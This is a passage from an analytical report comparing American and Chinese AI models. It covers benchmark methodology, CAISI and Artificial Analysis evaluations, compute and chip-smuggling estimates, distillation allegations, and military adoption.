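A much larger revision followed in late October. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, explains that 60% of the weight now goes to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure understates the gap to models that anyone could download, because it counts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released. The best downloadable models were GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek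 V4.1 Flash, which scored 32 points each, 26 behind Claude Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3 had scored 60 on an earlier version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*.

V4.1 Flash is also the model that Bloomberg Intelligence used to measure a 3% gap. It got 97% of the Anthropic model's score on LiveBench. On the new index, what appears to be an updated version got 55% of Opus 5.5's score.

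IT之家 attributes the change to private questions, which remove points that models had gained by practising on public ones. That is probably part of the explanation, but the October revision also gave much more weight to long practical tasks, and nobody has published a version of the index that makes only one of these changes. Developers outside China also practise on public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an essay in a newsletter on AI research, says this is standard at a remarkable number of laboratories, many of which buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. If both countries' developers do this equally and with equal success, the scores rise and the gap stays the same. Public tests understate the gap only if Chinese developers do it more, or if their models gain less from it outside the tests. The essay suggests that something like the second may be true of GLM-5.3.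 It accepts the model's published scores as real but says the model is probably narrower than the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What percentages do to a gap

Even with an agreed test, a difference in percentages can mislead, because a one-point gain near the top of the scale represents a larger improvement than one in the middle. Comparing odds corrects for this. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, so their odds of a right answer were 9 to 1 and 24 to 1, and GPT-5.5's odds were 2.7 times as high. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of scores.

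| Test | Chinese model | American model | Difference in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 44 | 78 | 34 | 4.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 96 | 6 | 2.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 81 | 7 | 1.5 |
| LiveBench | 81.1 | 83.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The PortBench gap is nearly six times as wide as the GPQA gap in points, but its odds ratio is less than twice as large. The SWE-Bench Verified gap is slightly wider than the GPQA gap in points but much narrower in odds.

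Scores near 100% also depend heavily on a few questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so GPT-5.5 got about 8 wrong and V4 Pro about 20. If six questions had faulty answer keys and both models lost marks on all six, removing them would leave GPT-5.5 with 2 errors and V4 Pro with 14, and the ratio of odds would rise from 2.7 to about 7.5. Whether or not GPQA contains six such questions, a test can't distinguish a modest gap from a large one when scores are this close to the maximum.

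The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the steady fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure. If a Chinese model solves 50% of a test and an American one solves 60%, the gap is 17% of the higher score. If both have quadrupled their odds a year later, they solve 80% and 86%, and the gap is 7%, although the American model's odds are still 1.5 times the Chinese model's. LiveBench's new questions work against this effect, so part of the fall from 15% to 3% may well be real. A ceiling does not explain the small size of the latest gap, because the gap is small in odds too and V4.1 Flash was nearly as good as the Anthropic model at what LiveBench tests.

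Converting scores into months also causes disagreements. Epoch AI reports that open models trailed by an average of 8 points on its general index in 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took about eight months to make that gain, yet Epoch puts the average lag at four months. These figures can differ because a sudden jump by the leader immediately widens the gap in points, while the lag in months is only the time since the leader passed the follower's current level.

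*How far behind are open models?*, an essay that estimates lags by comparing when closed and open models first pass the same score, raises two further problems. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. Benchmark organisers usually test more closed models, which may give them more chances of such a run and so exaggerate their lead. It is also unclear which date a lag should be assigned to. DeepSeek's R1 passed one threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview passed it in September 2024. That could be the gap in September, when OpenAI moved ahead, or in January, when DeepSeek caught up.

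### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within hours it led the coding ranking on Arena, a site where users compare two models' outputs and vote for the better one. No Chinese model had led that ranking before, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The ranking covers front-end coding, which scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes as creating appealing web pages.

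The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its general index. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint study of K3's hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the study's scores to one decimal place.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, July version | 57 | 60 (Claude Fable 5), 59 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
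| GDPval-AA v2, professional tasks (Elo) | 1668 | 1760 (Claude Fable 5) |
| AA-Briefcase, office projects (Elo) | 1543 | 1574 (Claude Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench, hacking | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| "The Last Ones", simulated network attack | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 on average |

K3 was almost level with Fable 5 on office projects. If the ratings work like those in chess, Fable 5's 31-point lead means its work would win about 54% of direct comparisons. On ExploitBench, K3 had less than half the American score. It achieved the test's most serious outcome on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven of ten.

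K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking a month earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the simulated network. UK AISI and CAISI call their study preliminary, and they could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide. The simulated network also has no active defenders. These limitations could not plausibly account for all of a 44-point gap.

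K3 was much better at some kinds of work than at others, and private questions do not explain the contrast. AA-Briefcase, one of the tests on which K3 did best, uses only private tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). ExploitBench, where it did badly, is public. A company choosing a model to build websites and an official worried about cyberattacks could therefore look at the same release and correctly reach opposite conclusions about the gap.

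In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi estimated that the model as a whole lagged by at least four months and most likely six, but warned that few people had yet been able to try it. He noted that a preliminary score on Epoch's general index put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which would mean that a large model had arrived on schedule. Moonshot's own tests did not show parity either. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

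K3 had fallen from third place to ninth by mid-September as newer American models passed it, according to The Korea Times. The top three models in July were within three points of one another, so small differences could move a model several places. The estimated gap also depends on release dates. Thezvi observes that Chinese developers look one day further behind on every day without a release and then appear to catch up all at once, so an estimate made in the week of a launch will tend to be the smallest of the season.

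### Comparing models built in different ways

The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain K3's uneven results. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, those answers would have covered general knowledge, programming and office tasks but very little hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. K3 would then perform like Claude on ordinary benchmarks but fall short on ExploitBench. Whether Moonshot did this is a separate question; thezvi believes it did, but thinks distillation accounts for only part of K3's ability.

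Distillation is a plausible explanation, but a company that put little effort into hacking skills would get the same pattern without it. GLM-5.2 does not show the pattern. CAISI put it about six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking, so weakness at hacking isn't a general trait of Chinese models.

How much a model writes before it answers can matter as much as how it was trained. CAISI gives every model the same token budget, while Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows. GLM-5.3 used 170 million tokens to complete an earlier version of the index, compared with a median of 72 million for comparable models. A model that writes this much benefits from Artificial Analysis's rule and may run out of tokens under CAISI's. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' and gives token budgets as one likely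 reason.

Effort settings, which control how long a model reasons, can change scores substantially. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher on the October index at its maximum setting than at its low one, while the cost of each task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. At the low setting it would score about 35, only three points above V4.1 Flash at its maximum. The 23-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between Opus 5.5, the American leader, and the best downloadable Chinese models. Thezvi makes a related complaint about K3, whose benchmark results all came from maximum effort and typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did in similar tests.

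Cost comparisons are just as unstable. In July, Artificial Analysis put K3's cost at $0.94 per task on the general index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. But on the longer projects in AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. A Chinese model with a low price per token can be expensive per completed task, and the price ranking depends on which tasks the tester picks.

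Some of the tests suit certain model designs better than others. GLM-5.3 reads only text, so in the part of the index that uses long professional documents, it gets only the extracted text, while models that accept images also get pictures of the pages. Being unable to read charts is a real limitation, but it is different from weak reasoning. The index is also mainly in English, and Artificial Analysis scores other languages separately. A Chinese ministry that wanted a model for Chinese-language work would learn little from the scores of 65 and 47.

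The choice of grader may also matter. AA-Briefcase is graded by panels of AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which the company chose so that no model would be graded only by models from its own developer. If American models tend to favour the same style of report, these panels would not remove that bias. K3's near-tie with Fable 5 in July suggests that any such bias is small, although a model trained on Claude's outputs would presumably have picked up some of that style.

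Testing American models with their safeguards on can make the gap look smaller. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level filters off. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with its filters on and found that Anthropic's system passed about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to the weaker Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 would have scored 20 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on those tasks, answering them itself would have raised its index score by roughly 1.6 points, about half of its July lead over K3.

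K3's safeguards blocked none of its attempts at the hacking tasks. The difference between what K3 and a filtered American model will do for an ordinary user is therefore smaller than the gap between 32 and 76, and K3 could even do more.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in both countries

Psychologists face a version of this problem when they give the same test to two populations. The test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in both, so that two people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. A vocabulary question about cricket fails this condition if only one group grew up with the game, because the difference in scores would then reflect exposure to cricket as well as vocabulary.

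CAISI's combined score, which comes from item response theory, assumes invariance, meaning that each task has the same difficulty for every model. Suppose instead that the tasks in the three tests where V4 Pro did worst were harder for Chinese models than for American models of equal ability, enough to cut their odds of success by 44%. On CAISI's scale, that is a handicap of 100 points on those tasks. With CAISI's weights, the overall Chinese score would be very roughly 50 to 70 points too low, which would add about a month to the estimated lag at the pace of American progress last winter and spring. This would be a moderate failure of invariance, and it would have to be several times as severe to turn a two-month lag into an eight-month one.

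CAISI's table allows a crude check. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had nearly the same overall score as V4 Pro, so under invariance the two should do about equally well on each test, and they mostly do. Their scores are within 3 points on the hacking, software and science tests that both took, and V4 Pro is ahead by 3 to 7 points on mathematics. V4 Pro differs more from the larger Opus 4.6, beating it on mathematics but scoring 14 to 17 points lower on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. V4 Pro's uneven profile is close to that of at least one American model, which counts against the idea that these tests work differently for Chinese models as such. Two pairs of models are weak evidence, though. Psychologists usually want hundreds of test-takers in each group before they test for invariance, and CAISI's whole chart has 35 models.

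Comparisons between models also depend on whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for, which psychologists call construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks did not clearly define the ability they were supposed to measure, and only 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models. The review was not about China or the United States, but if a test's makers haven't established that it measures reasoning, a gap on that test is poor evidence that one country's models reason better than another's.

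### The case against CAISI, and its defence

In its article on the V4 Pro evaluation, The Decoder warned that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It compared CAISI's chart, where the gap between the American and Chinese lines widens, with the Artificial Analysis index, where it found that the gap had stayed roughly constant. The suspicion is reasonable on its face, given CAISI's role in promoting American standards and Lutnick's triumphant summary of its 2025 evaluation.

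Sceptics have some grounds to question the evaluation. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, one of the tests on which V4 Pro trailed most, so they cannot check it for mistakes. As of May, CAISI had promised an in-depth description of the test only for some future date.

CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded every American model that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token than V4 Pro. On the seven of nine benchmarks used for the comparison, counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The exclusions make sense for a customer choosing between two similar products, but they leave out the expensive American frontier models, next to which V4 Pro would have looked far cheaper per token. Even so, CAISI's headline finding on cost favoured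 DeepSeek, which one would not expect if the office were skewing its results against DeepSeek.

CAISI's main defences of its capability results are that it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and that its score for DeepSeek's model on GPQA-Diamond matched DeepSeek's own. The match makes it less likely that CAISI mishandled the model, deliberately or carelessly. But when CAISI fixed the set, it could still have chosen subjects in which American models were already known to be strong, and in 2025 it had seen DeepSeek's earlier models do badly at hacking.

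Evidence from organisations outside government supports CAISI's estimate more than the accusation. Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, and CAISI's estimate of eight is well within Epoch's range. Artificial Analysis, a private company, also measured a wider gap after it shifted most of the weight in its scoring to private or hidden tests and long practical tasks, as one would expect from CAISI's contrast between DeepSeek's benchmarks and CAISI's own. The claim that the gap is growing has much less support. Epoch's lag for open models in 2026 is short by past standards, the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence shrank all year, and CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 in July was smaller than its figure for V4 Pro in May.

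CAISI could answer much of the remaining criticism by publishing its task-by-task results for the public benchmarks, which would not expose any private questions.

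## Estimating what cannot be tested: unreleased models, computing power and military use

CAISI's method requires downloading the model, which outsiders cannot do if a company or army keeps it private. Analysts instead judge such a model from the chips, electricity, people and published methods that went into it, and from leaks and spying. Most of the public work concerns computing power, because only a few factories make AI chips and large data centres are visible from space.

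### Chips, smuggled and rented

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The figures come from customs records and production data, and they include the chips China makes itself. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's.

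Peak speed makes Chinese chips look better than they are. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. A cluster of Huawei chips will therefore usually do less training than its size in H100-equivalents suggests.

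Smuggled chips are the largest unknown in estimates of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total, which would then be about 2 million. If the estimate for the remaining chips is right, the total would range from 1.6 million to 2.9 million, depending on the amount of smuggling. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the mismatch, although two customs services can also record the same shipment differently.

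AI chip production inside China is easier to bound because it depends on a scarce part, high-bandwidth memory, which feeds the chips data fast enough to keep them busy. In its study of Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these give Nvidia a lead of about 99 to 1, so Huawei would produce around 1% as much compute. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. The exact figures may well be wrong, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous margin for Huawei to match Nvidia.

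A decision in Washington could change China's total computing power much faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers the effect of exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips from the United States to China in a year. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those chips would provide one and a half times China's estimated total at the end of 2025. After the May summit in Beijing, The Cipher Brief reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but that none of the chips had arrived because Beijing was steering its companies towards domestic ones. An estimate of China's computing power therefore depends partly on a forecast of American and Chinese trade policy.

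Customs records show where a chip is, but its user may be in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this became a large gap in American controls. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were for companies headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared able to rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers.

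BIS issued a rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. ChinaTalk had argued that without such checks the American government could not know how China uses its compute, so the rule may improve the estimates as well as restrict the supply. The estimates will still be incomplete, because the threshold applies to a single data centre or a linked group, and a company that rented 500 chips at each of several unconnected sites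 would stay below it.

### Data centres and power

Outsiders can estimate the computing power of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 megawatts of electrical power for its computers. The estimate combines satellite images, a model that infers electrical power from cooling equipment, company statements, and data on the availability and efficiency of chips. On these figures, the site has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

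Power alone would have given a poor estimate of Horinger's computing capacity. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI has nearly 900, judging by Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which estimates that the company had 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Applying OpenAI's ratio to Horinger would give about 150,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure. To avoid this error, an analyst has to know which chips are inside, and cooling towers do not reveal that. The Horinger estimate relies on company statements and chip supply data to identify the chips, so it is not an independent check on those sources.

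Satellites cannot show what the chips are doing either. The same building could be used to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or recommend videos. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, and even OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute for research and training. The ratio of 72 to 10 between the two countries is therefore a poor guide to the ratio between their best-equipped projects. If Beijing put a fifth of China's estimated two million H100-equivalents into one secret project, that project would have about 400,000, roughly what OpenAI had altogether at the end of 2024. Nothing public suggests that Beijing has done this. Satellite images might show the buildings, but a government that wanted to deter such a project by threatening to disable it would also have to know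 what was running in them.

### From compute to months

Analysts can convert a shortage of compute into time because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Suppose that the compute needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, that both sides have the same methods, and that the rival has 1/*R* of the leader's compute. If its compute stays the same, the rival can build the leader's present model after

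T = ln R / ln a years.

For a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and a threefold improvement each year, T is 2.30/1.10, or 2.1 years (about 25 months). With a sixfold improvement each year, T is about 15 months.

The answer depends heavily on how fast the compute needed falls, and estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, including an older one from Epoch AI that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, an improvement of 2.8 to 4 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places models evaluated on different tests on a single scale. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's essay on software progress says that almost all the evidence points to the compute needed falling by a factor of several each year,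 possibly ten or more. Threefold a year is therefore near the low end of the range, and sixfold is a reasonable middle value.

A measured lag can be shorter than 15 months even if these rates are right, because the formula and the measurements cover different periods. The formula gives the time a rival must wait to build the model the leader has today, while CAISI and Epoch AI estimate how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the rival's current one. At that earlier date the leader had worse algorithms and also far fewer chips. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If the compute in the leader's training runs grows at the same pace and its algorithms improve threefold a year, the two gains multiply to a 12-fold advance each year. The lag is then ln 10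 / ln 12 years, or about 11 months.

The table gives both answers for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Months until the rival can build the leader's present model | Months since the leader was at the rival's present level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 11 |
| 6 times | 15 | 9 |
| 10 times | 12 | 7 |
| 60 times | 7 | 5 |

The last row uses an estimate of how fast followers improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach each score level on the Artificial Analysis index. It combines the levels using weights that the author admits are subjective, and finds that the compute needed falls sixtyfold a year. In the comments, one reader calls this an overestimate and finds the 16 to 26 times a year at several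 individual levels more reasonable, if slightly high. The same reader thinks threefold is too low for followers, because estimates based on the first stage of training leave out distillation and later refinements.

Followers should improve faster than leaders. A developer that knows an ability is possible, has read how others achieved something similar and can buy answers from a model that already has it will waste fewer experiments. But the sixtyfold figure depends on benchmark scores, so it counts any gains from training aimed at benchmarks as improvements in efficiency. If many of the cheapest models at each level were Chinese, using the figure to predict how far Chinese models lag would also be circular.

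The formula can also understate a deficit, because it assumes that a new algorithm helps everyone by the same factor. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that saves half the compute in a tiny training run and 99.9% of it in a very large one. It cites earlier research that traced most of the apparent progress in the first stage of training to a few such algorithms. A rival with a tenth of the compute trains smaller models and would gain less from the same discoveries.

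With plausible inputs, the backward-looking lag is between 5 and 11 months, which includes the 7 or 8 months that Epoch AI and CAISI measured. This is mildly reassuring about released models. Uncertainty over smuggling shifts the lag by only about three months if the leader advances twelvefold a year, because the high estimate of China's total is 1.8 times the low one.

For hidden models, the method gives only a rough upper limit. It can suggest that a rival with few chips probably has no secret model far beyond the leader's. But it cannot rule out a secret discovery that lets the rival train models with a tenth of the computing power, which would cancel a tenfold deficit without appearing in any customs record.

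### People, papers and leaks

Counts of researchers and papers are the easiest evidence to collect, but the result depends on what the analyst counts. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), testimony to the Senate intelligence committee by a political scientist at George Washington University, counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 and China had 29. China looked much stronger on its number of computer science graduates and on some counts of journal articles. Ding argued that conferences are the better guide because the field moves so fast.

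Papers can also show what equipment a rival uses. Ding and a colleague reviewed published accounts of Chinese language models and found that 17 were trained on Nvidia chips and only three on Chinese ones. He and two co-authors concluded from such evidence in 2023 that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind. DeepSeek released R1 about sixteen months after the testimony, and Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023. The counts of universities and chips may have been accurate, but they were a poor guide to the models' capabilities, as were the hardware comparisons made before R1.

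Another weakness of a technical paper is that the company decides what to put in it. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gave a training cost of $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI call this figure misleading in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory they issued in September 2026. They say it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek extracted from American models. Analysts who took $5.6 million as the full cost of a near-frontier model would have overestimated how efficiently Chinese engineers work, and so how good their next model would be.

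Leaks and human sources can fill in what companies omit. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyzes a leaked transcript of remarks by Liang, DeepSeek's founder, on Huawei's systems and his own company's computing resources. It checks his claims against public disclosures, technical papers and supply chain data, much as an intelligence analyst would. It also examines whether Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Even a genuine transcript records only what one person chose to tell his audience. An executive may exaggerate a chip shortage when he wants more chips and play it down in front of investors.

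Governments also have evidence that outsiders can't inspect. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 with the help of Anthropic's Fable model. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, he also claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between routes into American models to avoid detection, had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips, and had used such chips in Thailand. Nobody could learn these things by testing K3. If the claims are true, a public estimate of Moonshot's compute based on Chinese customs records would be too low. But the administration did not publish the evidence, and it was then defending export controls that the accusation helped to justify.

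### What a copied ability shows

Distillation makes it harder to infer a model's ability from the inputs used to build it. A company that trains on a stronger model's answers gets some of the benefit of that model's compute without owning the chips. The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports that, according to the September advisory, distillation lets Chinese models keep closing the gap without the same spending on research, compute and electricity.

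The advisory says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought access through "transfer stations" (grey-market resellers that conceal where a request comes from) and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies conclude that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work rather than a supplement to it.

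There is good evidence of large-scale copying. Anthropic had reported in February that three of the companies used more than 24,000 fake accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Insider. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million of those exchanges. After K3's release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained Claude's text, although some of that text could have come from web pages where other people had posted it.

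The claim that copying is the core of Chinese development has weaker support. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion copied tokens would be a tiny part of the data. They could still matter a lot in the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason step by step and use tools. The advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek and Moonshot used and the skills the companies wanted, but does not estimate how much worse R1 or K3 would have been without the copying.

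Some entries in the lists are also odd. GPT-5 appears among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released it months after the original R1. The entry makes sense only if the agencies mean later versions, such as V3.1. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. These problems are a reason not to treat every item as evidence of theft, but they do not undermine the main accusation.

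Chinese officials reject the charges, saying that China's AI sector made its progress independently and respects intellectual property, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*. Moonshot had not replied to the accusation when that article was published, though it said that K3 turned computing power into ability more effectively than its predecessor. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) found outside experts who were also sceptical, some because of the lack of evidence and others because of K3's technical innovations. They were speaking in July, before the agencies published their lists.

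The origin of an ability hardly matters for judging what a rival can do today. An attacker with a copied hacking model can break into the same networks as one with the original. Origin does matter for predicting what would happen if the copying stopped, and whether the rival could ever move ahead. Distillation requires a stronger model that the copier can access. Training on Claude's answers can bring Moonshot close to the Claude that Anthropic sells, but it gives Moonshot no direct access to the abilities of a model that Anthropic keeps internal.

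A developer may copy another's work because it is cheaper, even if it could have done the work itself. American companies make the same choice with Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding platform, built its main model on a base model from Moonshot. Few people would conclude from this that Americans are unable to train a base model.

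A skill that the Chinese company could not have copied would be better evidence of independent ability. The November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party contains a possible case, although it argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. The report says that in September an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete hacking tools by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so Z.ai would have had trouble copying from it. Z.ai may still have had indirect help. The advisory says that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and better general reasoning probably makes a model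 better at hacking.

The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. But the gap in their own example is five months, which is little different from six, and Epoch AI's index of hacking ability put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have stronger evidence than they could publish.

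American companies may soon provide a test of how much distillation matters. The agencies advise them to alter their answers subtly when they suspect a copier, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that they can secretly send suspects to a weaker model. If copying matters as much as the agencies say, these defenses should increase the lag. But the November rule on rented chips affects the same companies at the same time, so a growing lag could come from either the defenses or the rule.

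### From a good model to national power

A good model adds to national power only through diffusion. Ding's testimony distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce breakthroughs first, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and adopt them across the economy. The two often go together, but a country with strong laboratories and slow adoption has what Ding calls a diffusion deficit, and assessments based only on its laboratories will overrate it.

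To measure the difference, Ding divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking published by a United Nations agency, into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank on the innovation indicators was 13.8, close to the American average of 11.9. On the diffusion indicators, China averaged 47.2 and the United States 26.9. Ding found the same pattern in particular technologies. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. China was a leader in mobile payments and high-speed rail, but Ding considered these exceptions.

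The most recent of these figures predate ChatGPT, and China may have reduced the deficit since then. American intelligence agencies now describe it as driving AI adoption at scale, and cheap open-weight models remove one of the obstacles Ding identified in 2023, the cost of language models for small and medium-sized Chinese businesses. Chinese open models can also raise American diffusion, as when Airbnb uses Alibaba's models for customer support. Advanced economies normally grow this way, and Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity gains in high-income countries come from knowledge that originated abroad.

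Ding says his argument applies less to military power, where being first may matter more. But he notes that an armed force can field an advanced system early and still take a long time to spread it through all its branches.

The Cipher Brief also considers adoption more important than model quality, but expects adoption to favour China. Its article argues that a three-to-six-month lead in models is almost meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Beijing can direct civilian companies into military work, while Washington must first legislate, procure and debate. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side with faster deployment, better operational data and closer links to its command systems.

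The article gives plenty of evidence of obstacles to American military use of AI. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or rely on them where an enemy has cut communications. Anthropic put the first frontier models on classified American networks, but refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Estes says that most military AI programmes stall between a prototype and a trusted system because they lack clean data, secure places to run the system and clear authority to use it.

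The evidence that China has solved these problems is much weaker. The article mentions autonomous drone programmes and swarm doctrine, but its example of a named Chinese model in military use is DeepSeek, which has a role in modernising military healthcare. Any large armed force would face the obstacles Estes lists, and China's has fought fewer recent wars from which to collect operational data. Even if the state can order a company to cooperate, the data must still be labelled and commanders must still be persuaded to trust a machine's advice. The article also cites a ranking that puts the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, but this measures civilian use and the article gives no Chinese figure for comparison. The argument is convincing as a warning about American procurement, but less so as an estimate of the military balance, because it compares documented American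 difficulties with Chinese intentions.

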